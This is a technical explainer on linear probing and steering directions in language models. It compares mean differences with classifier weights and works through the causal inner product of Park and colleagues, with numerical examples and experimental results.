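The simplest candidate for the concept direction is the mean difference, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average embeddings of the two classes. In the example, the average woman is at (1, 0) and the average man at (−1, 0), so Δμ = (2, 0).

If the texts come in counterfactual pairs, the mean difference is the average of the pairs' differences, and a few pairs with large differences can dominate it. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) therefore scales each difference to length 1 before adding them up. For two pairs with differences (10, 0) and (0, 1), the mean difference is about 6 degrees from the first axis, and the sum of the scaled differences is 45 degrees from it.

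The mean difference takes no account of how the embeddings vary within each class. The second candidate corrects for this with the covariance matrix Σ, whose entries are the average products of the centred coordinates. Multiplying every embedding by Σ^(−1/2) whitens the data, so that the variance is the same in all directions and the coordinates are uncorrelated. A probe that uses the mean difference in the whitened coordinates computes

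$$(\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\mu)\cdot(\Sigma^{-1/2}h) = (\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu)\cdot h ,$$

so in the original coordinates its weight vector is Σ⁻¹Δμ. In the example,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = (2,-2),$$

which is the direction of the best predictor.

Linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s, also finds the direction Σ⁻¹Δμ. Its usual formula replaces Σ with the within-class covariance Σ_W, which measures deviations from each class's own mean. With balanced classes, each class mean lies ½Δμ from the overall mean, in opposite directions, so Σ = Σ_W + ¼ΔμΔμᵀ. If u = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, then Σu = (1 + ¼Δμ·u)Δμ, so u is a multiple of Σ⁻¹Δμ. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than the dot product with this direction.

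Ridge regression connects the two candidates. Take n centred embeddings, half of them labelled +1 and half −1. Then Xᵀy is the sum of the positive embeddings minus the sum of the negative ones, which is (n/2)Δμ, and XᵀX is nΣ. Substituting both into the ridge solution gives

$$w = (X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y = \tfrac12\left(\Sigma + \tfrac{\lambda}{n} I\right)^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and w points along Δμ. When λ goes to zero, w tends to ½Σ⁻¹Δμ. The penalty thus sets the direction as well as the fit, as the four texts show:

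| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 40 | λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of w | (1, −1) | (1, −0.8) | (1, −0.29) | (1, 0) |
| Texts classified correctly | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse. For this case, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that as the penalty goes to zero, the weights approach the part of Δμ perpendicular to every training embedding's deviation from its class mean. This vector gives all training texts of one class exactly the same score, a perfect fit of the kind that Cover's result guarantees for any labels. It is not the true discriminant, because new texts also deviate in other directions.

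### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings, in which each coordinate is an electrode or a small volume of tissue. They often took a large weight to mean that the signal came from that location. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a surgeon who relied on a map of these weights could cut in the wrong place. One of their examples has the same structure as the four texts, with a heartbeat as the noise. In another, the best classifier gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

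Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which shows where in the data the signal lies. A filter must both respond to the signal and cancel the noise, and cancelling the noise can turn it far from the signal's direction. In the example, language moves the embeddings along (1, 1), and the filter (1, −1) is perpendicular to that. The pattern for gender is (1, 0), because changing the gender changes only x₁. Single coordinates of a language model's embeddings seldom have a clear meaning, so here the pattern matters mainly as the displacement of the embedding when the concept changes.

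A filter w can be converted into a pattern a. Call the filter's output s = w·x and write each centred embedding as x = a s + ε, where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with s. Multiplying both sides by s and averaging gives Σw = a Var(s). Only the direction matters, so the conversion is usually written

$$a = \Sigma w .$$

For the four texts, Σ(1, −1) = (1, 0), as expected. In general, the discriminant's pattern is ΣΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ, the mean difference, which a researcher can compute without fitting a probe.

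The conversion is accurate only if the filter is. At λ = 4 it gives (1, 0.44) for the four texts, and as λ grows the result tends to (1, 0.8). A heavily penalized probe fails to cancel the language, so its output varies with x₂. If the labelled embeddings are available, it is therefore better to compute the mean difference directly than to convert a ridge probe.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and a known true pattern. The weights of an unpenalized logistic regression correlated with that pattern at only 0.44. A ridge penalty raised the correlation to 0.76, but the weights were still large in a corner of the grid that contained no signal. These false weights recurred across datasets, so they would have passed a significance test. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99.

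### When the data do not determine the weights

If the classes are linearly separable, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution. Its loss doesn't determine a direction either, because scaling up any separating direction brings the loss towards zero (*Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression*, 2018). The direction therefore depends on the training algorithm. Marks and Tegmark (2023) note in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, but a run that stops early may end up at a different one.

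Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the penalty used to fit a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B changes which features the probe relies on. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The team fitted one logistic probe without a penalty and three with increasing penalties. All four classified 98–100% of the training statements correctly. Of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalized probe, about 23 were still in the top 30 with the weakest penalty, 18 with the middle one and 4 with the strongest.

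Tiwari and colleagues concluded that "the features the LR probe relies on" is not well defined unless one chooses an arbitrary value for the penalty. They switched to a vector that doesn't depend on a penalty, which they got by predicting the embeddings from the truth labels and from whether each statement was negated. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, the probe's vector is a filter and the new one is a pattern.

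### Detecting and steering

A filter with a cross-validated penalty is the natural choice for detecting a concept in more texts of the same kind, because detection requires cancelling noise. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best filters had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 on held-out texts, while the mean difference had 0.60–0.89.

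This advantage depends on the noise staying the same. If language affected x₂ with the opposite sign in a new source of texts, x₁ − x₂ would double the noise instead of removing it. This is why Marks and Tegmark whitened the mean difference only when they tested it on the dataset it came from. On other datasets of true and false statements, the plain mean difference was about as accurate as logistic regression for the two larger LLaMA-2 models, but less accurate for the smallest.

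Steering requires a vector that moves an embedding from one value of the concept to the other. Adding the mean difference (2, 0) to the French man's embedding gives (3, 2), which is the French woman's embedding. Adding the filter (1, −1) instead gives (2, 1). The probe outputs +1 for female, but the language coordinate has dropped from 2 to 1, and no real text has this embedding. Later layers may respond to it in ways that have nothing to do with gender.

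Marks and Tegmark compared candidate directions for truth. They computed the directions from statements about cities, added them to the embeddings of false statements about Spanish vocabulary, and measured how far the model moved towards calling the false statements true. A score of 1 means that the model became as confident as it was for true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the mean difference scored 0.77 and the logistic weights 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

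The gap in the smaller model may be partly due to differences in the lengths of the added vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement's representation would give the same output on that vector's own probe as the average true statement. A logistic vector at an angle θ to the mean difference is then cos θ times as long as the mean difference, so it shifts the representation less.

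Sadeghi and Becker dealt with this by comparing directions at an equal side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on neutral Wikipedia sentences. They also tested the directions in between, (Σ_W + cI)⁻¹Δμ for 13 values of c. With balanced classes, these are the directions of ridge probes with λ = nc. The table gives c in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, and steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. To avoid selection bias, they chose the best c on one half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other.

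| Concept | Model | Best c for detecting | Best c for steering | Effect at c = τ | Effect at best c | Same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 3 | 32 | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
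| Sentiment | Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

In every row, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detector was. The same held in 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and layer. It is less clear whether an in-between direction beats the mean difference. For sentiment it beat it by 27–56%, but in those runs the probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 and a short closing phrase. When both used the same texts, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The 1.87 for Gemma is mostly due to the mean difference having become much weaker.

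We can explain most of this pattern by assuming that only the part of the push along Δμ affects the output. A direction's effect relative to Δμ's is then its cosine with Δμ multiplied by how many times harder we can push along it for the same side effect. The best detectors had cosines of roughly 0.25–0.46, and we could push along them only 1.3–1.5 times as hard, so they should steer weakly. This rule predicted where steering would work best in all six cases. It underestimated the effect of the in-between directions for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, so movement perpendicular to Δμ must have some effect too.

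Other comparisons are mixed. In early experiments with gender in the model GPT-J, Fabien, of SaferAI, found that classifier weights failed almost completely as a direction for changing the model's predictions. He later added that the mean difference worked nearly as well as a much slower method. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, found that classifier weights worked better than averaged embeddings for editing facts in LLaMA-2, for example to make the model place Paris in Germany. Edits succeeded 69% of the time with the weights of a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes, and 55% of the time with averaged embeddings. However, they scaled each country's average to length 1 before subtracting one from another. If the averages were not centred, they had a large part in common, and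 their difference may have been too short to have much effect on the model.

Galeone and colleagues computed the mean difference between questions about invented things and questions about real ones. It perfectly detected the questions about invented things, but adding it to Gemma's embeddings made the model refuse less often and make up more facts. This may be because the two sets of questions also differed in structure, and the mean difference includes every average difference between them. Or recognizing an invented name and declining to answer may be separate concepts, so steering along the first need not produce the second. The mean difference is a sensible default for steering, but its steering effect needs to be tested separately from its detection accuracy.

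A successful test doesn't prove that the direction represents the concept it is named after, either. Marks and Tegmark also computed a mean-difference direction from texts with likely and unlikely last words, none of which stated facts. It scored 0.70 when used to make the 13-billion-parameter model accept false translations, almost as high as the direction computed from true and false statements about cities.

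### Ablating and comparing

Ablation removes the component of each embedding along a direction, and the result depends on which vector is used. Removing the filter direction (1, −1) from the four texts moves the women to (2.5, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) and the men to (1.5, 1.5) and (−2.5, −2.5). The woman still scores higher than the man within each language, and a new probe would have an AUROC of 0.75. Removing the mean difference direction (1, 0) leaves one woman and one man at each of (0, 2) and (0, −2), so the embeddings no longer distinguish the women from the men.

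For any dataset, removing the component along Δμ makes the two class means equal, so the ridge formula gives w = 0 for every penalty. No ridge probe can then recover the concept from the examples used to compute Δμ, although the class means will differ slightly on new examples.

Comparing directions is harder, because filters and patterns behave differently when the coordinates change. Multiplying x₁ by ten also multiplies the mean difference in that coordinate by ten, but a probe's weight on x₁ must be divided by ten to give the same output. Sadeghi and Becker had to account for this when they moved directions between models, using linear maps they had fitted between the models' embeddings on neutral text. A mean difference passes through the map from the first model to the second. A probe for the first model takes that model's embeddings as input, so they combined it with the map from the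 second model back to the first.

The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases this was a smaller share than the probe kept. This is only weak evidence that the directions that detect a concept are more similar across models than the directions that change it, because the two percentages measure different things and the maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

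Even within one model, the angle between two concepts depends on which kind of vector represents them. In the four texts, gender and language vary independently. The mean differences point along (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language, which are 45 degrees apart. The best filters are (1, −1) for gender and (0, 1) for language, which are 135 degrees apart. Neither angle reflects the concepts' independence. Whitening with Σ makes the mean differences perpendicular, since (1, 0)·Σ⁻¹(1, 1) = 0. This works only because the four texts are balanced. If most of the French texts were about women, the whitened angle would also reflect that imbalance. The causal inner product whitens with the covariance of the unembedding vectors instead, so it doesn't rely on a particular collection of texts.

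## What is the causal inner product, and how is it computed?

An inner product defines lengths and angles. It turns two vectors u and v into the number uᵀMv, where M is a fixed symmetric matrix. The squared length of u is uᵀMu, which must be positive unless u is zero. If M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary dot product, or Euclidean inner product. Other matrices can stretch some directions more than others, so two vectors can be perpendicular under one inner product and not under another. Park and colleagues argued that a language model's training objective gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product. They proposed choosing M so that the vectors for concepts that can vary independently of each other are perpendicular, and called the result the causal inner product.

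### Training does not fix the angles

The training objective depends on a model's vectors only through the next-token probabilities, which come from the scores λ(x)·γ(y). Suppose we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, add the same vector β to all of them, and multiply every context vector by the inverse transpose of A. The new score is

$$\big(A^{-\top}\lambda(x)\big)\cdot\big(A\gamma(y)+\beta\big)=\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)+\lambda(x)^\top A^{-1}\beta .$$

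The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. The old and new vectors therefore give the same probabilities for every text, so the training objective has the same value for both.

The angles between concept directions can change even when the model's scores do not. In an invented model, the unembedding vectors are (3, 1) for "king", (2, 3) for "queen", (1, 0) for "man" and (0, 2) for "woman". Going from male to female adds (−1, 2), and going from commoner to royal adds (2, 1), so the two differences are perpendicular. If we double the first number of every unembedding vector and halve the first number of the context vector, changing it from (2, 0.5) to (1, 0.5), the four scores are still 6.5, 5.5, 2 and 1. But the gender difference becomes (−2, 2) and the royalty difference becomes (4, 1), which are 121 degrees apart. Someone who measured only this second model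 might conclude that it represents being female as partly opposed to being royal, although it behaves exactly like the first.

Under fairly mild conditions, the embeddings of two models with the same next-token probabilities can differ only by an invertible linear change of this kind. *All or None* (2024) reviews proofs that this holds if the models have the same number of dimensions and sufficiently diverse vectors. In experiments with finite data, *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) found that the embeddings of separately trained models came closer to being linearly related as the models and datasets grew.

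The change does not affect the dot product of a context vector with the difference between two unembedding vectors, because A and its inverse cancel. Park and colleagues built their theory on such products.

### From word pairs to a probe

In their framework, a concept W is something that the text so far influences and that in turn influences the next word. They consider only concepts with two values, such as male and female, and assume that the word itself reveals the value, so "king" always counts as male. Y(0) and Y(1) are the two words of a counterfactual pair.

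Two concepts are causally separable if a word exists for every combination of their values. Male/female and English/French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian are not, since no word can be French and Russian at once.

The vector γ_W is the unembedding direction of W if every counterfactual pair satisfies

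$$\gamma(Y(1))-\gamma(Y(0))=\alpha\,\gamma_W,\qquad \alpha>0 .$$

The factor α may differ between pairs, so the differences need not have the same length, but they must all point the same way. The measurement theorem follows in one line, because the softmax denominators cancel when we divide one probability by another:

$$\log\frac{P(Y(1)\mid x)}{P(Y(0)\mid x)}=\lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(Y(1))-\gamma(Y(0))\big)=\alpha\,\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma_W .$$

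In the original invented model, (2, 0.5)·(−1, 2) = −1, so "queen" should be e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 times as likely as "king". This matches their probabilities of 27% for "queen" and 72% for "king".

So γ_W acts as a linear probe that predicts which word of a pair comes next, given that one of them does. Computing γ_W requires no labelled texts, so the direction can't pick up accidental correlations in a collection of texts, as a trained probe can. But Lee and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't cover ordinary probing. A trained probe may find a different direction, and the theorem applies to it only if that direction matches γ_W.

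### Changing one concept and not the others

Steering requires a direction in the space of context vectors. Park and colleagues define it with pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second text should make female words more likely, but once we know the gender of the next word, both texts should give the same probabilities for every concept that is causally separable from gender, such as language. If subtracting the first text's context vector from the second's gives a positive multiple of the same vector λ_W for all such pairs, then λ_W is the steering direction of the concept W.

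This direction must satisfy two conditions for every concept Z that is causally separable from W:

$$\lambda_W\cdot\gamma_W>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda_W\cdot\gamma_Z=0 .$$

Both follow from the measurement theorem, because the log-odds within a pair for Z are a multiple of λ(x)·γ_Z and must be the same for the two texts. The same reasoning applied to steering gives the intervention theorem: adding tλ_W to a context vector leaves the log-odds within every pair for Z unchanged and raises the log-odds within a pair for W in proportion to t.

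For example, suppose "king" is at (−2, 0), "queen" at (0, 1), "roi" at (0, −1) and "reine" at (2, 0). The direction from male to female is γ_W = (2, 1), and the direction from English to French is γ_Z = (2, −1). Steering by adding γ_W raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by γ_W·γ_W = 5, but it also raises those of "roi" against "king" by γ_W·γ_Z = 3, so the model becomes more likely to write in French. Adding (0.5, 1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 2 and leaves those of "roi" against "king" unchanged.

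In two dimensions, we can find (0.5, 1) by looking for a vector perpendicular to (2, −1). In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, the same approach would require the directions of 4,095 other concepts, which Park and colleagues considered infeasible.

### One matrix for both directions

Suppose we had a causal inner product, meaning a matrix M for which γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0 whenever W and Z are causally separable. The vector Mγ_W would then have a zero dot product with every such γ_Z and a positive one with γ_W. Those are exactly the two conditions on a steering direction, so

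$$\lambda_W = M\gamma_W ,$$

up to a positive factor. This is the unification theorem. It turns a direction computed from words into one for steering, so nobody has to find pairs of texts that differ in a single concept.

The theorem assumes that there are d − 1 concepts causally separable from W, where d is the number of dimensions, and that their directions together with γ_W form a basis. With fewer such concepts, several vectors would satisfy the two conditions. The theorem also assumes that all these concepts have exact directions.

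The theorem is simpler in new coordinates. If we multiply the unembedding vectors by M^(1/2) and the context vectors by M^(−1/2), the dot products between them stay the same, and so do the model's probabilities. In these coordinates, the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product, and each concept's unembedding and steering directions are the same. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) starts from such coordinates to describe how models might represent categories by their attributes.

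### Why the inverse covariance

To find M without listing thousands of concepts, Park and colleagues assume that causally separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary. If we draw a token at random and learn that it is French, this should tell us almost nothing about its gender. More exactly, when γ is the unembedding vector of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ should be independent. The proof needs only that they are uncorrelated, which means

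$$0=\lambda_W^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\lambda_Z=\gamma_W^\top M\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,M\gamma_Z .$$

If M is the inverse of Cov(γ), the product M Cov(γ) M is just M, and the condition becomes γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0, which is the definition of a causal inner product. The formulas that people use in practice are therefore

$$\langle\gamma_W,\gamma_Z\rangle_C=\gamma_W^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma_Z,\qquad \lambda_W=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma_W .$$

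Suppose the four words above belong to a larger vocabulary whose vectors have covariance matrix diag(4, 1), so the two coordinates have variances 4 and 1 and are uncorrelated. The inverse of this matrix is diag(0.25, 1).

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean cosine of γ_W = (2, 1) and γ_Z = (2, −1) | (2×2 − 1×1) / (√5 × √5) | 0.6 |
| Causal inner product of γ_W and γ_Z | 2×2/4 − 1×1/1 | 0 |
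| Steering vector Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W | (2/4, 1/1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Its dot product with γ_Z | 0.5×2 − 1×1 | 0 |
| Its dot product with γ_W | 0.5×2 + 1×1 | 2 |

Whitening halves the first coordinate of the unembedding vectors and doubles the first coordinate of the context vectors. γ_W and the steering vector then both become (1, 1), as the unification theorem requires.

The inverse covariance also removes the ambiguity in the angles. Multiplying the unembedding vectors by A changes their covariance to A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the factors of A cancel in the inner product. In the model with "man" and "woman", doubling the first coordinate changed the covariance from diag(1.25, 1.25) to diag(5, 1.25), but the causal inner product of gender and royalty stayed zero.

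The independence assumption applies to the vocabulary, with every token counted once, however rare it is. Park and colleagues chose this because real texts may well contain accidental correlations between separable concepts, but a vocabulary can contain them too. If it consisted only of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", the causal inner product of gender and language would still be zero. If "reine" were missing, perhaps because the tokenizer splits it in two, the only remaining French word would be male. The covariance would become diag(0.89, 0.67), and the whitened cosine of gender and language would rise from 0 to 0.5. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, so one missing word hardly matters, but a language whose female nouns were mostly too long to be single tokens would cause the same error.

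### The diagonal matrix that nobody knows how to choose

The inverse covariance is not the only matrix that fits the assumptions. Take d mutually separable concepts, scale their directions to length 1 under M, and make them the columns of a matrix G. The directions are perpendicular under M, so GᵀMG = I and hence M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. The independence assumption makes GᵀM Cov(γ) MG diagonal as well. Combining the two gives the explicit-form theorem:

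$$M^{-1}=GG^\top\qquad\text{and}\qquad G^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}G=D ,$$

where D is some diagonal matrix with positive entries. A symmetric d-by-d matrix has d(d+1)/2 free numbers, and making d concepts perpendicular fixes only d(d−1)/2 of them. The remaining d numbers, 4,096 of them for LLaMA-2, are the entries of D. Park and colleagues set D to the identity, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, and wrote that they "do not have a principle for picking out a unique choice".

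In the example, setting D = diag(1, ¼) doubles the length of the language direction relative to the gender direction. The two are still perpendicular, and the steering vector for gender still points along (0.5, 1). But the difference between "king" and "reine", (4, 0), changes both concepts, and its angle with the gender direction grows from 45 to 63 degrees. So D doesn't affect how to steer one of the separable concepts or whether they are perpendicular, but it does affect how similar related concepts appear. If English/French and French/German have a causal cosine of 0.5 in some model, part of that number comes from the convention used to choose D.

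### A recipe for another model

The method needs only the model's unembedding matrix and a list of word pairs:

1. Take the unembedding vectors of all V tokens and subtract their mean. With the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix Γ, compute Cov(γ) = ΓᵀΓ/V.
2. List word pairs that differ only in the concept, and keep those in which both words are single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so that word has no unembedding vector of its own.
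3. Subtract the first word's vector from the second's in each pair and average the differences. Divide the average by the square root of its causal inner product with itself. The result is γ_W.
4. Choose a small number c and solve (Cov(γ) + cI)u = γ_W. The solution u is the steering vector.
5. For each pair, recompute the direction from the other pairs and take the causal inner product of that direction with the pair's own difference. Do the same for the differences of randomly chosen word pairs.
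6. Add multiples of u to the context vectors of some texts and recompute the probabilities. Check both the pairs that should change and those that should not.

Centring is needed for the covariance but not for the differences, where the mean cancels. The context vector in step 6 must be taken after any final normalization, because that is the vector the model multiplies with the unembedding vectors.

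The filter in step 2 removes many words but can't remove ambiguous ones. The French words "bas" and "est" are single tokens in LLaMA-2, but the same tokens also begin "basalt" and "estuary", so each token's vector has to represent both uses. Park and colleagues thought this added a lot of noise to their results.

The term cI in step 4 works like the ridge penalty. Without it, directions in which the tokens barely differ get very large weights. Park and colleagues used the plain inverse in 2023. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, added a multiple of the identity to a related covariance matrix that often has no inverse. But a larger c brings cosines closer to their Euclidean values. With Cov(γ) = diag(4, 1) and c = 1, the cosine of γ_W and γ_Z is 0.23 instead of 0, and as c grows it approaches 0.6. It is therefore best to try several small values of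 c and see whether the conclusions change.

Leaving out the pair being tested is essential when there are few pairs. Unrelated differences in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, but each is partly aligned with any average that includes it. If n differences are perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine between each one and their average is 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four pairs. If the average excludes the pair being tested, the cosine is 0, which is the correct result for unrelated differences.

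### What the method found in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. Ten concerned verbs, such as the change from "accept" to "accepts", and four were pairs of languages. Most of the others came from a standard set of analogies, such as countries and their capitals. The number of usable word pairs per concept ranged from 4 for pronouns and their possessives to 63 for singular and plural nouns.

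The relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats", failed the comparison with random word pairs. A shortage of data probably isn't the reason, because male/female succeeded with 11 pairs and this relation had 13. The failure is reassuring because it shows that the procedure doesn't find a direction for every list of word pairs.

Most of the concepts were nearly perpendicular to each other under the estimated causal inner product. The exceptions mostly made sense. Verb concepts overlapped with other verb concepts, and language pairs with other language pairs. Capitalization overlapped with every language pair except French/Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, while German capitalizes all nouns. These overlaps are more informative than the near-zero inner products because, as Lee and colleagues note, even random concepts are nearly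 perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.

To check the independence assumption, Park and colleagues plotted λ_W·γ against λ_Z·γ for all 32,000 tokens. The two were uncorrelated for gender and English/French, and correlated for two related verb concepts. But they had computed the steering directions as λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, so the covariance of the two plotted quantities is γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z. This is the causal inner product, so the plot had to match the earlier result. An independent check would need steering directions obtained from pairs of texts.

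Surprisingly, the ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2. The causal inner product still improved on it in some cases. For example, the direction from frequent to infrequent words had a high Euclidean cosine with many unrelated concepts, but a much lower cosine under the causal inner product. In Google's Gemma 2B, only the causal inner product gave angles with a sensible pattern. Park and colleagues suggested that this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors for reading tokens and for predicting them.

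*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the good Euclidean results. Two sets of vectors with different angles between concepts may have the same training loss, but gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a model's numbers, can still lead to one set rather than the other. The paper shows that, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, gradient descent can make independent concepts almost perpendicular under the ordinary dot product.

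Whitening can also make embeddings match human judgements less closely. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared words' positions along concept directions with people's ratings of the same words. The correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, and whitening lowered them, probably because people's judgements of different qualities are themselves correlated.

To test the measurement theorem, Park and colleagues computed a French-to-Spanish direction from 35 pairs of translated words. They then took its dot product with the context vectors of about 430 passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias. The products were mostly negative for French and positive for Spanish, even though the passages weren't used to compute the direction. The male/female direction did not separate the two languages. The result shows that a direction computed from a few dozen word pairs applies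 to ordinary text. The test is fairly easy, though, because the dot product estimates whether the next word is more likely to be Spanish or French, and any competent model can predict that from part of an article.

For steering, GPT-4 wrote texts such as "Arthur was a legendary", and Park and colleagues kept 15 after which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king". They added the male-to-female vector and, for comparison, two others. The capitalization vector raised the log-odds of "King" against "king" but hardly affected those of "queen" against "king". The French-to-Spanish vector changed neither. The intervention theorem predicts these results. Adding tλ_W changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by tλ_W·(γ("queen") − γ("king")), which does not depend on the text, so the log-odds results from 15 texts are no more evidence than the result from one.

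The most likely next word depends on the text, and "queen" did not always become the most likely as quickly as it did after "Long live the". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word became "her" and then "woman", with "queen" second. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", the fragment "em", which can begin "emperor", was the most likely for a while before "queen" overtook it.

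*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied almost the same method to Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using all 28 pairs of eight European languages. Most language pairs had a clear direction, although the direction was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish. Steering shifted the log-odds between translated words in the expected direction, but it gave only limited control over the text the models wrote, and its effect depended heavily on the context and on how the tokenizer split the words.

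### Odds are not probabilities

A gap in the intervention theorem may explain some of this difficulty. The theorem determines the odds within each pair of words, but many words belong to no pair for the concept. Suppose "king", "friend" and "queen" are the only possible next words and have scores of 2, 0 and −2, which gives "friend" a probability of 12%. Halfway through the change from "king" to "queen", steering has lowered the score of "king" by 2 and raised that of "queen" by 2, so all three scores are 0 and the probability of "friend" is 33%. Repeating the step lowers it to 12% again.

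Park and colleagues observed such leaks in Gemma 3 4B in their work on softmax geometry. They took a text ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" and steered the model's next word from verbs such as "maintain" towards forms such as "maintains". When they added a probe vector directly to the context vector, much of the probability went to the unrelated word "to" partway through the steering. In their view, this addition confuses two spaces, because a probe vector belongs with the unembedding vectors, not the context vectors.

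The alternative, dual steering, moves in small steps. Each step solves an equation like the one in step 4 of the recipe, but uses a covariance that weights every token by its current probability, so the direction changes as the model's prediction changes. Dual steering preserved the probabilities of unrelated words better than adding the probe vector did, both in Gemma and in a model that matches images to captions. The comparison did not include steering with the fixed Cov(γ)⁻¹, so it doesn't show how much that older method changes those probabilities.

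### Where the theory applies

All four theorems depend on the formula that turns a context vector and the unembedding vectors into probabilities, so they hold only for the final layer. An embedding from layer 16 of LLaMA-2 passes through 16 more layers before it reaches that formula, and the proofs do not connect its angles with other vectors to the covariance of the unembedding vectors. Lee and colleagues warn against citing these results to support probes and steering vectors at middle layers. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a separate inner product for embeddings that depend on the input, because the causal inner product concerns a fixed set of output tokens.

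The theory also requires concepts that can be expressed as word pairs, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Concepts like "animal" or "Golden Gate Bridge" have no natural opposite to form such pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement by representing a feature such as "is an animal" as a vector with a definite length, instead of a direction between two opposites. The extension still applies only to the final layer.

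## Does the causal inner product reveal structure the model has learned?

Most causally separable concepts in LLaMA-2 are nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, as Park and colleagues predicted. This is evidence about the model only if other sets of vectors would have behaved differently. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argued that they would have behaved the same way. After whitening, the study found the same right angles among nonsense categories, and even in an untrained unembedding matrix.

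### Nonsense categories and an untrained matrix

Their main target was Park and colleagues' later work on hierarchies, which gives each category, such as "animal", a vector ℓ of definite length. In whitened coordinates, the dot product of ℓ with a word's unembedding vector should be the same positive number for every word in the category and zero for all other words. If one category contains another, the theory predicts that the step from the larger to the smaller is perpendicular to the vector of the larger:

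$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0 .$$

Roughly, learning that an animal is a mammal tells us more about it but doesn't make it more of an animal. For the same reason, ℓ_animal should be perpendicular to the difference between two kinds of animal, such as ℓ_mammal − ℓ_reptile. The theory also predicts that the vectors for several kinds of animal form the corners of a polytope, which is a triangle for three kinds and a tetrahedron for four. Plots of the vectors in Gemma 2B agreed with these predictions.

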